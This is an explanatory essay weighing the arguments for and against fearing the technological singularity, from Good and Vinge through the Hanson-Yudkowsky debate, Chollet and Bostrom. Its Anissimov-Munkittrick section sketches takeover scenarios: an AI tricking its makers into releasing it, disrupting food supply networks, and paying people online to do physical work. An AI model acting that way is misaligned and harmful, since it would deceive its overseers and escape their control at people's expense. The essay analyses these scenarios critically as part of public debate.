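# Should the singularity be feared? The opposing arguments and how to debate them in public

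## What "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" mean, and which questions are in dispute

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology changes too fast for people to predict or control it. Most versions of the idea depend on artificial intelligence (AI). If machines could design better machines, each generation might produce its successor faster than the last, and human abilities would fall far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) wrote in *The Singularity* that the possible results include a cure for all known diseases, an end to poverty, and an end to the human race. Sceptics argue that the event is impossible, remote, or likely to be so gradual that the name is misleading.

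For decades the discussion took place mostly outside universities, in popular books and on internet forums. It became urgent in 2026, when AI companies reported that their own systems were doing a growing share of AI research and, as Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), some industry leaders declared that the singularity had begun. By the autumn, people disagreed about whether measurements made inside the AI company Anthropic already showed progress speeding up. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, assessed those measurements in November.

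### The vocabulary

An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining process in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) roughly defines that pace as advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. The paper describes a loop in which AI systems that become better and faster at research in effect enlarge the research workforce, which then produces even better AI systems. It estimates that once AI systems match human experts at this work, at running costs like today's, one leading company's computers could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

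Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. It may or may not lead to an intelligence explosion. Each round of improvement could yield less than the one before as researchers use up the easy discoveries. The process could also stall because of bottlenecks that intelligence alone does not remove, such as a shortage of computing power or data, a few tasks that resist automation, or a training run that takes three months no matter who designed it. Chan and colleagues list all of these as frictions, and call the evidence that AI could overcome them preliminary and in places mixed.

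In August 2026 the self-improvement loop was only partly closed. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure, as Axios noted. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved (*Automating AI Research*, 2026). His forecast is about recursive self-improvement, and someone could accept it in full and still expect no intelligence explosion.

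Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip design, or chip production. Software improvements can feed back soonest, since developers need only train a new model, while new chip factories take longest. An explosion might run on software alone or on software and chip design together, or it might need all three. Even a proof that software progress must fizzle out on its own would therefore leave the slower kinds of explosion possible.

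A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Chalmers suggests that it should surpass the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers describe it by its speed and by how many actors, such as companies or countries, share in it. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. It is narrower than safety, because a system perfectly aligned with someone who wants to seize power would help him do it.

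### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He added that people would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that writers often omit when they quote the passage.

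Good gave an early statement of the alignment problem in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that the intelligence explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against him as a forecaster but does little damage to his argument, because no step in it involves a date. The argument's real gap is that it doesn't establish how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to build. A series of ever smaller improvements at ever longer intervals would satisfy every premise without producing an explosion.

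The word "singularity" has a separate history. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled him speaking of accelerating technology as approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used the word in a 1983 magazine article and made it widely known with *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The paper defines the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would cause it, and he saw four ways this could happen: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

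Vinge explained the expected speed by analogy. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster, and a mind that ran such experiments much faster still would pull ahead of us by a comparable distance. The analogy makes a large jump imaginable but gives no rate. Vinge based his date on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if the event occurred before 2005 or after 2030. That window has about four years left. Chalmers distrusted forecasts based on hardware because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

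The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a different claim, about technology in general. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that each technology provides tools for building the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially, doubling about every ten years. Ten doublings in a century would multiply the rate by 1,024, and the century's total progress would equal roughly 15,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Kurzweil's own estimate was about 20,000 years, because he thought the doubling time was also getting shorter. In his account, growth rates stay finite and the curve has no break. The singularity is the period when progress becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow. He expected people to merge with their machines and civilisation to remain human.

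Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distinguished these ideas in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He observed that their modest forms support one another: change accelerates, smarter minds would make a stranger future, and intelligence can improve intelligence. Their strong forms, however, conflict. If smooth curves let us date inventions decades ahead, as Kurzweil holds, then Vinge is wrong that the future beyond superhuman minds is unpredictable. And if machines take over research and work at electronic speed, as Good's argument suggests, progress will outpace any curve fitted to the human record. Evidence against one of these claims may therefore not count against the others. A slowdown in the long historical trend would weaken Kurzweil's case but not Good's, which requires only a machine that is good enough at design.

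In mathematics a singularity is a point where some quantity becomes infinite, and in one version of the technological singularity, computing speed would do so. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are computer programs. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and the next three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers, who traces this "speed explosion" to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, notes that the laws of physics prevent speed from becoming infinite. He uses "singularity" for Good's explosion whether or not any quantity becomes infinite, and most of the serious argument since has been about the finite version.

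### Four questions in one

"Should we fear the singularity?" combines four questions: whether it will happen, how fast it would happen, whether it would be harmful, and whether anyone can do anything about it. People may be unafraid because they think it is impossible, slow, benign, or beyond anyone's influence, and these are quite different opinions.

Vinge took seriously the possibility that the answer to the opening question is no. He cited Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against thinking machines, and described a world in which hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Some objections of this kind address a different question. Searle argues that a machine might behave intelligently without understanding anything, but Chalmers points out that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or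 not they were conscious.

Disputes about speed can concern how quickly AI systems improve inside the laboratories or how quickly everyone else's life changes, which could be much slower. Axios observes that companies must redesign their work and employees must decide when to trust the systems. Chan and colleagues add that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if experiments, supply chains and regulation still take time. A person who says "it will be slow" may mean either kind of change, and evidence about one will not answer her if she meant the other.

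Kurzweil is the clearest example of someone who expects enormous change and thinks it will be benign. He predicted that superhuman intelligences would appear to ordinary people as "their transcendent servants". Chan and colleagues accept that an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures by years or decades, but they see three dangers: AI could advance faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of the systems, and whoever held the best systems could escape the checks that other institutions place on power. Of these dangers, only loss of control requires the machines to have aims their makers did not intend.

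The last reason for not fearing the singularity is that people cannot influence it. Vinge doubted that any law could prevent it, but he believed people could still shape the conditions in which it began. A thorough fatalist would deny even that. Unlike the other reasons, this one offers no comfort, because the fatalist may agree that disaster is coming and merely see no point in spending effort on it.

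Because the reasons are distinct, answering one does not answer the others. A follower of Penrose who becomes convinced that machines can do research may still say that superintelligence is a century away. There is no point in proving to Kurzweil that change will be fast, because he has been saying so since 2001, or in listing dangers to a fatalist, who will accept them all. The questions are sometimes connected, though. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus copies and spreads itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time, so the faster the designs arrive, the further vaccination lags behind the virus. Someone who changes her mind about speed may then have reason to reconsider harm as well.

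Suppose a reader named Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that AI systems will take over AI research within ten years. If they do, she sees a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion and a 50% chance of a slow climb. If there is an explosion, she sees a 20% chance that it ends in catastrophe. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from an explosion is therefore 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%. She then reads that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and she raises the 10% to 60%, which raises her overall estimate to 6%.

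Ruth has changed her mind only about how likely AI systems are to take over AI research. She still thinks that an explosion is no more likely than a slow climb and that it would probably end well, so she hasn't become an alarmist. But the change is important, because her overall estimate is now six times what it was. Even if she became certain that AI systems will take over AI research, that estimate could reach only 10%. Raising it further would take evidence about speed or harm.

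### The feeling and the judgement

Whether 6% is frightening depends partly on Ruth's temperament. Fear is an emotion, and a person can feel it without judging that a risk warrants action, or the reverse. A passenger may be afraid throughout a flight he knows is safe, and a householder may insure against fire without dreading one.

From the start, writing about thinking machines has mixed the fear of being surpassed with the fear of being harmed. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines might come to think more intelligently than we do, a danger that "can give us anxiety". Turing supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, but said that even then we would feel greatly humbled as a species. The anxiety he described is at least partly about rank. An off switch would not relieve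 it, and people could reasonably feel it about machines that never hurt anyone.

Chalmers argues, without appealing to feeling, that an intelligence explosion would be one of the most important events in the history of the planet, so even a small chance of one is reason to think about what forms it might take and whether we can influence the outcome. This is hard to fault as a case for thinking, which takes little effort, but it isn't enough to justify more disruptive measures. Many improbable disasters would be momentous if they happened, so a government asked to slow down an industry needs some estimate of how probable this one is and how far the measure would reduce that probability. Ruth's 6% might justify a good deal of action if a modest precaution would halve it, but very little if no precaution would reduce it.

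People who agree that the stakes warrant action can want opposite things. Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Chan and colleagues, writing when companies were trying to automate their own research, want governments to find out how far that automation has gone and to develop ways of constraining an intelligence explosion before one starts.

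## Ten reasons to fear and ten reasons not to: Danaylov's two lists of 2012

The blogger Nikola Danaylov, who runs Singularity Weblog, argued both sides of the question in 2012. He posted *Top 10 Reasons We Should Fear The Singularity* on 22 May and *Top 10 Reasons We Should NOT Fear The Singularity* on 18 August. The first list gives extinction, enslavement, world war, economic collapse, rule by a benevolent AI dictator, loss of our humanity through merging with machines, environmental catastrophe, loss of historical records, the conversion of all matter into computers, and change itself. The second gives immortality, freedom, utopia, abundance, a healthy environment, an end to drudgery, travel through space and time, the preservation of history, the conversion of all matter into computers, which is also on the first list, and the embrace of change.

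### Matching the items

On the environment, Danaylov first argues that human destructiveness has grown with technological power, and that people who can make a "better" rainforest will see no reason to keep the old one. In August he predicts that no species need ever go extinct again and that we might bring lost ones back. In both posts he assumes that people will be able to revive and redesign living things, but he differs on what they will want to do with that power and gives no evidence for either view.

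The items on history come closer to a real disagreement. The fear is that digitisation destroys records. The example is NASA, which had admitted it could no longer recover much of its computer data from the Apollo missions. The hope is that storage is growing so fast, and people are recording so much, that nothing need be lost. But extra storage doesn't make old data readable, so it wouldn't solve NASA's problem. Measuring the losses could settle the disagreement. Danaylov says in May that we should quantify them and compare them with the gains, but he does not return to the idea in August.

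Work appears on both lists too. Both expect robots to take most of the jobs. The list of reasons to fear the singularity says the unemployed would have no income, so demand for the robots' products would collapse, while the other list says people would escape work they hate. The outcome depends on how people without wages would get a share of the goods, and Danaylov says only that the economic arrangement would be entirely new.

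The passage about matter is almost word for word the same in both posts, including a quotation from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*. It describes computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and the Matrioshka brain, a vast solar-powered computer built by dismantling the planets. Danaylov doesn't explain there why the prospect is frightening in the May post and attractive in the August one. Whether it should be feared depends on what happens to the people living on the planets. Some would call it paradise if everyone had willingly moved into the computer as uploaded minds, but it would be extinction if nobody had asked them.

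The last pair concerns attitudes. Danaylov asks why we shouldn't embrace change if it is inevitable. But inevitability is a poor reason to welcome something, and Danaylov himself begins the same post by refusing to accept death.

Danaylov barely answers the gravest fears. Immortality, freedom and peace are the opposites of extinction, enslavement and war, but describing them does not make the bad outcomes less likely. His closest thing to a rebuttal is a joking remark that we already know how to survive a robot uprising. He gives no probabilities in either post and rarely explains how an outcome would come about. For example, the reason he gives for machines enslaving us is that they are vastly superior to us. He lays out a chain of causes only for economic collapse.

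Danaylov ends the second post by granting that "many of the concerns are legitimate". He advises readers to understand the singularity and prepare for it instead of fearing it, as pilots make flying safe through knowledge and skill. The advice is sensible, but the comparison fails for the worst case, human extinction. Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes, and no one would survive an extinction to learn from it.

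The blog Global Political Awakening reprinted Danaylov's two lists on consecutive days in August 2012, with an editor's note explaining that its coverage had so far been entirely cautionary and that intellectual honesty required hearing the other side. In an infographic based on the fear list, Danaylov (2015) called the original one of the most popular posts in his site's history. The editor's motive was good, but readers of both lists would have found two sets of predictions and very little argument between them.

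### When a benefit is a reason not to fear

A benefit makes a danger less frightening only if it makes the harm less likely or less severe. Rapid vaccine design would do that for someone afraid of an engineered plague, but immortality would not do it for someone afraid of extinction. Immortality may still be a reason to accept the danger, as a patient may accept an operation he has good reason to fear. That decision depends on how large the benefit is, how likely the harm is, whether the harm could be reversed, and what would be lost by waiting.

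In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates when launching a superintelligence would increase the life expectancy of people now alive. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might find treatments for ageing. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it they have about 1,400, their life expectancy if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch would kill everyone with probability *x*, it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

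This compares launching now with never launching, but people could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose Ruth, the reader who saw a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion ending in catastrophe, has 40 years left to live. A superintelligence that went well would give her 400 years, and one that went badly would kill everyone immediately. Launching today gives her an expected 0.8 × 400 = 320 years.

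Now suppose the launch is delayed by ten years, and Ruth has an 8% chance of dying of something else in the meantime. If safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe to 10%, she can expect nearly 10 years of waiting plus 0.92 × 0.9 × 400 years afterwards, or about 341 in all, so the delay is worth it. If research cuts the risk only to 18%, her total is about 311, and she would do better to launch at once. The choice depends on whether the system becomes safer faster than people die, and hardly at all on how many years a successful launch would give her.

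Bostrom's more elaborate models give similar results. The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting is pointless if the research achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if it works very quickly. Unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow, the best delay is usually less than ten years. He favours moving fast until the system exists and then pausing, often for months or a few years, because researchers can learn most by testing the system itself. He also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

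His basic timing model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying each year and an average of 40 years left, which implies that 2.5% of people die annually. But 170,000 deaths a day in a population of some eight billion is only about 0.8% a year, and waiting looks better at that lower rate.

A larger omission from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is people not yet born. They lose little if the launch comes ten years later but everything in a catastrophe, so even a fall in risk from 20% to 18% could justify the wait. The mathematician Olle Häggström attacks the paper on this ground in *Full speed ahead!*. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He thinks nobody should launch a superintelligence without the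 consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that the paper does not mention consent. In a LessWrong forum discussion of the paper, Bostrom told a similar critic that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people. He thought the view worth working out because it might be one part of a more plausible ethics.

An earlier essay, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, concluded that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors should be willing to accept more. Both that figure and 97% come from explicit models, so anyone who quotes such a threshold should also say whose lives it counts and what alternative it assumes.

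### Two pairs whose authors answer each other

In January 2011 Michael Anissimov, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the singularity the biggest threat to humanity. He argued that an advanced AI could copy itself, work around the clock, improve its own design and develop self-replicating machines, and that it might destroy the conditions we need to live simply because nobody had made it care about us. In *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, the bioethicist Kyle Munkittrick (2011) disputed one premise, that the AI could act on the world outside computers. He argued that an AI that fired nuclear missiles would destroy its own power supply. If it tricked its makers into releasing it, it would still need a factory that ran without people, supported by an entire economy that also ran without them.

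Readers objected that an AI could starve cities by disrupting the networks that move food, and that nobody would keep a useful AI locked up. In the comments under a reprint, Munkittrick answered that an AI would lack raw materials, machines it could operate without human help, and a secure supply of electricity. He conceded that damage to communications could be severe and that the threat would be different in a far more automated world, though he thought such a world was a long way off. A reader then made perhaps the best point in the exchange, that an AI could earn money online and pay people to do its physical work. The same reader noted that Munkittrick was arguing against an overnight disaster, while Anissimov had made no claim about speed.

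The dispute in this pair is about a mechanism, so later events can provide evidence about it. Munkittrick gave the car as an example of a machine that is useless without a human, but driverless taxis now carry passengers. AI companies also sell systems that browse the web and operate computers, much as his critics expected. But mines and power stations still depend on people.

Munkittrick also said he would start to worry when an economy ran solely on robot labour. Few writers on either side name such a condition. But his would come too late to serve as a warning, because in that economy an AI would already have everything he said it lacked. When Futurismic's *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Singularity* set the two arguments side by side, a commenter who was evidently Anissimov challenged Munkittrick, or anyone else, to a point-by-point debate.

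A deeper exchange began in April 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired*. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building devices molecule by molecule) and robotics posed a new kind of threat, because their products might copy themselves and because individuals, not only states, might be able to make them. He proposed relinquishment, which meant no longer pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, condemned this as an attack on free inquiry. Kurzweil disagreed with Joy mainly about the remedy. He too rejected relinquishment, but in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001) he remarked that people often paired him with Joy as optimist against pessimist even though he shared Joy's concerns about self-replicating technologies.

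John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, wrote the most careful reply. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused Joy of looking at technology in isolation from the society that regulates, buys and protests against it. Forecasters of the 1950s had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and the worried neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl then drastically slowed the industry. Brown and Duguid thought futurists tended to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", taking every step after the first for granted.

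Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, then addressed Joy's best point, self-replication. They argued that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings, which people can change, as they did when sanitary codes curbed the spread of disease. They also cited Thomas Malthus, whose reasoning implied that by 2000 the population would have grown 256-fold and food production only ninefold. The population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept up.

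Their remarks about machines are out of date. They thought computers were nowhere near the linguistic competence of a five-year-old, and that robots could not learn in any significant way. The argument about society does not depend on those remarks, but it applies only to dangers that give a warning first. Some of the resistance to nuclear power came from people who had seen accidents, and those accidents left society able to respond. Such resistance would not help against a first accident that killed everyone.

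Brown and Duguid also thanked Joy for raising the alarm, because they believed that warnings by Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped prevent the futures the two men predicted. If they were right, a failed prediction doesn't prove that the warning was pointless, and a reassuring essay can do harm if it persuades people to leave the response to others.

### Five checks for later exchanges

These three pairs suggest five checks that can help readers find the true statements in any exchange about the singularity. Both sides should be discussing the same claim and the same span of time, since "it will not happen overnight" is compatible with "it will happen". Each side should explain the steps that lead to the outcome it predicts and answer the other's best point. Finally, someone should name an observation that would decide the matter and that people could make while there is still time to act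 on it.

| Check | Danaylov's two lists | Anissimov and Munkittrick | Joy, and Brown and Duguid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same claim | Rarely; the items on history come closest | Yes: whether an AI could act on the physical world | Yes: whether society can restrain self-replicating technology |
| Same time span | Neither list gives dates | No: one side means overnight, the other sets no speed | Partly: one side thinks time is short, the other expects decades for some technologies |
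| Stated mechanism | Only for economic collapse | Yes, on both sides | Yes, on both sides |
| Answer to the best point | No | In part: the reply disputes the AI's powers and ignores its goals | Yes, on self-replication |
| Deciding observation | None | An economy run solely by robots, which would come too late | None; the reply relies on past cases |

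## Could one AI project leap far ahead? Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 to 2026

An intelligence explosion could happen inside one project within weeks (usually called a local takeoff) or spread through the whole economy over years (a shared takeoff). After a local takeoff, one system, or the few people who controlled it, could decide everyone's future. In a shared takeoff, many companies, governments and AI systems would still have to bargain and could hold each other back.

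In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, whether one AI project could leap far ahead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI making itself more capable very quickly. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should be working out how to make it friendly. But they disagreed about how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

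Hanson expected rapid change but doubted that one team would capture most of the gains. He thought the most likely route to machine intelligence was emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed copy of a scanned human brain, and he predicted that the world economy would then take between a month and a year to double.

### An AI that works on its own mind

Yudkowsky's argument starts with how people improve things. Natural selection produced the human brain, people used their brains to invent science, and science helps them solve problems such as how to build a bridge. But what they learn from building bridges doesn't change the design of the brain. An AI that understood its own program could use what it learned to redesign itself. If it found a better way to retrieve memories, it could adopt that method and then look for the next improvement with a better mind.

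Self-improvement can stall, as Yudkowsky showed with two examples. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster. If it optimises itself, it becomes slightly faster once and then has nothing left to improve. Eurisko, an AI system written by Doug Lenat, could revise its rules of thumb and even its rules for revising them, but after a while it found no more useful changes. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would either stall like this or improve very rapidly, because only a narrow range of diminishing returns would make progress gradual enough for people to follow.

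Yudkowsky expects the race mainly because of human evolution. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people, and the five million years since the two lineages separated left evolution little time to build complicated new machinery. Yet people can do far more, so he inferred that small changes in the design of a mind can have very large effects. In 2011 he guessed that researchers were about ten major insights short of a working general intelligence, and he pictured the first prototype running on a 2 GHz processor, the kind found in an ordinary computer.

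How far self-improvement would go is a quantitative question, which Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same ratio, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

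The corresponding number for an AI is how much further improvement it gets from each improvement it makes to itself. If the number is below one, progress fizzles out, and a million copies of John von Neumann achieve little more than one copy. If it is slightly above one, growth speeds up gradually across the world, because any one AI contributes only a tiny part of the total. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. If it is well above one and the gains return quickly, a single system can improve explosively. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent, and he leaves the size of the number as an open problem.

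### Tools, cities and farmers

Hanson had opened the debate by asking readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use the improved tools to improve them further, and keep the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. Hanson's nearest real case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team tried in the 1960s to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make it radically more productive, even at making tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that this was because a useful tool depends on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

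Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. If a team makes a tool 50% better, and that tool accounts for 5% of the team's performance, the team improves by only 2.5%, which may be too little to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half, the team improves by 25%. Engelbart could make it easier to copy and paste a sentence, but he could not improve the part of the brain that thinks of good sentences. This answer is convincing, and it means Engelbart's failure is no longer reassuring once the tools do most of the thinking.

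The two men also disagreed about what a mind is. Hanson thought a mind is powerful because of the many facts, routines and strategies it contains, and that an AI in a basement would begin with hardly any. He compared a mind to New York, which is powerful because it contains millions of people doing particular things. A new city built in the desert would attract few of them, even with a better street plan. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a definite design and function.

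Hanson attributed the gap between people and chimpanzees to culture, because language let people pass on what they learned and so accumulate knowledge. This accounts well for the long delay between modern brains and the first cities, which a better brain alone would not explain. But some change in the brain presumably made language possible, so Hanson's explanation does not refute Yudkowsky's point that a small change can matter greatly. At their live debate, Hanson granted that such a change may have happened, but he asked how many more remained to be found, since an AI in a basement would need a whole series of them.

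Hanson also argued from history that growth has suddenly and lastingly sped up three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and that the pioneers' advantage shrank each time. The first humans completely displaced their rivals. Farming spread partly by imitation, and invading farmers ended up as only about 20% to 50% of the population in the places he cites. Western Europe, where the Industrial Revolution began, had about 18% of the world's people in 1500. Hanson thinks it unlikely that more than half of people today descend from them, which would mean their share grew less than threefold. The advantage shrank as people became better at copying one another and more dependent on trade.

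Counting descendants makes the last case look milder than it was, because it leaves out how European states used their industrial lead to rule much of the world for several generations. Hanson accepts that the leading nation in a new transition might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. So a takeoff could be shared by his standard and still give a few actors a frightening amount of power.

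### Which history counts?

The 2008 exchange was a long series of blog posts, with guest contributions from James Miller and Carl Shulman. In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated for ninety minutes at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. The audience voted 45 for and 40 against before the debate, and 32 for and 33 against afterwards, as voters on both sides became undecided. The moderator called the tally highly unscientific. Hanson, who had opposed the motion, said that contrarians usually win such debates.

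They came closest to agreeing when an audience member asked whether a local takeoff would be more likely if AI moved faster from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability. Both said yes, if all other speeds stay the same. Hanson added that a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month. The length of a lead therefore matters relative to how fast everything is moving. In 2008 they had also agreed on a list of conditions that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest, such as how easily information leaks and whether early wins make later ones easier.

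Much of the rest was about method, and here they often talked past each other. Hanson wanted to use concepts that economists had already tested on many cases of growth. Yudkowsky objected that all those cases involved human brains of an unchanging design, so the models leave out the thing that would change. He accepted that forecasters should usually expect a new event to go like earlier ones of its kind, but he thought AI had no precedents, so one could only reason about causes and draw loose conclusions. He later complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its favourite analogy and refuses to consider any other. Hanson answered that he had never claimed there was one true analogy. He regarded the three transitions as weak evidence, though better than newly invented categories.

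Hanson and Yudkowsky both reasoned from history. Yudkowsky's best example, the rise of humans, is one of Hanson's three jumps in growth, along with farming and industry. Farming and industry are good guides to AI if growth jumps when innovations spread more easily, as Hanson believes, but not if it jumps when something redesigns the mind that does the innovating. We can't tell which explanation is right from three cases, none of them well understood.

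Yudkowsky's own attempt to reason without precedents shows the risks of inventing categories. He argued that an AI would probably take either less than a week or more than a century to reach superintelligence. A fast processor performs about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century, and he thought the number of steps needed could lie almost anywhere on a vastly larger scale, so it would probably fall outside that range. But he treated the number as completely unknown. People largely set the pace while they still choose the experiments and build the computers, and human projects very often take between a week and a century.

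Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for the book, reports that it ended without agreement. Hanson concluded that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much a mind's design matters compared with its contents, and about how many powerful design improvements lie close together. These were better questions than the one about analogies, because AI research could answer them.

### Chollet's objection

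François Chollet, who created the deep learning software Keras, attacked the whole idea in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that no intelligence is truly general. The human brain is specialised in the problem of being human, and a child who grows up without human culture never develops human abilities. He also argued that exceptionally clever people do not acquire exceptional power, and that it takes a civilisation, not one mind, to design better machines. Civilisation already improves itself, he wrote, but only at a steady pace, because every gain runs into new bottlenecks.

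Yudkowsky answered Chollet line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet had cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains only some of those problems, and that these are full of patterns. For a coin of unknown bias, a rule of Laplace's puts the chance of heads after *M* heads and *N* tails at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). After four heads in a row, for example, it gives tails a chance of 1/6. This rule will learn the bias of any coin, whereas a rule that always predicts heads with 73% confidence suits only a coin with that bias. A person is more general still, because she will also notice a repeating sequence such as heads, tails, tails. One method can therefore be more general than another even if none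 is perfectly general.

Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero against the claim that single minds depend on civilisation. The program taught itself the game of Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about it over centuries. This refutes the idea that a machine can never go far beyond human culture by itself. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. Researchers can't test a drug this way, because they have to give it to patients and wait to see whether it works.

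The strongest point in MIRI's reply is that "some experience is necessary" does not imply "a large amount is necessary". But Yudkowsky does not show that a small amount would be enough, so the same gap weakens his side. He also rebuts Chollet's claim of steady progress with a graph of world economic output, which has grown exponentially. The graph refutes Chollet's general statement about self-improving systems, but billions of people produced that growth, so it does not support the idea that one machine could do it alone. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that recent scientific progress has been steady, and blames bureaucracy.

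The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between them. He accepted that intelligence alone rarely explains why some people change history, but he thought scientific progress had been accelerating because people use its results to make further progress. The economist Bryan Caplan had earlier sided with Hanson on Econlib (2013). He went further and doubted superintelligence altogether, arguing that clever people who study intelligence do not become any cleverer. A reader pointed out that these people cannot rewrite their brains, while a program with access to its own code might be able to rewrite itself.

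### The record since 2008

Events have supported Yudkowsky's view of how general a single design can be. Developers trained large language models to predict text, and the same models could also translate, write programs and answer legal questions. They learned from the text itself, whereas Lenat's Cyc project, which Hanson defended in the debate, relied on people entering knowledge by hand. Hanson had also thought that emulated brains would probably arrive before other kinds of AI, but they did not.

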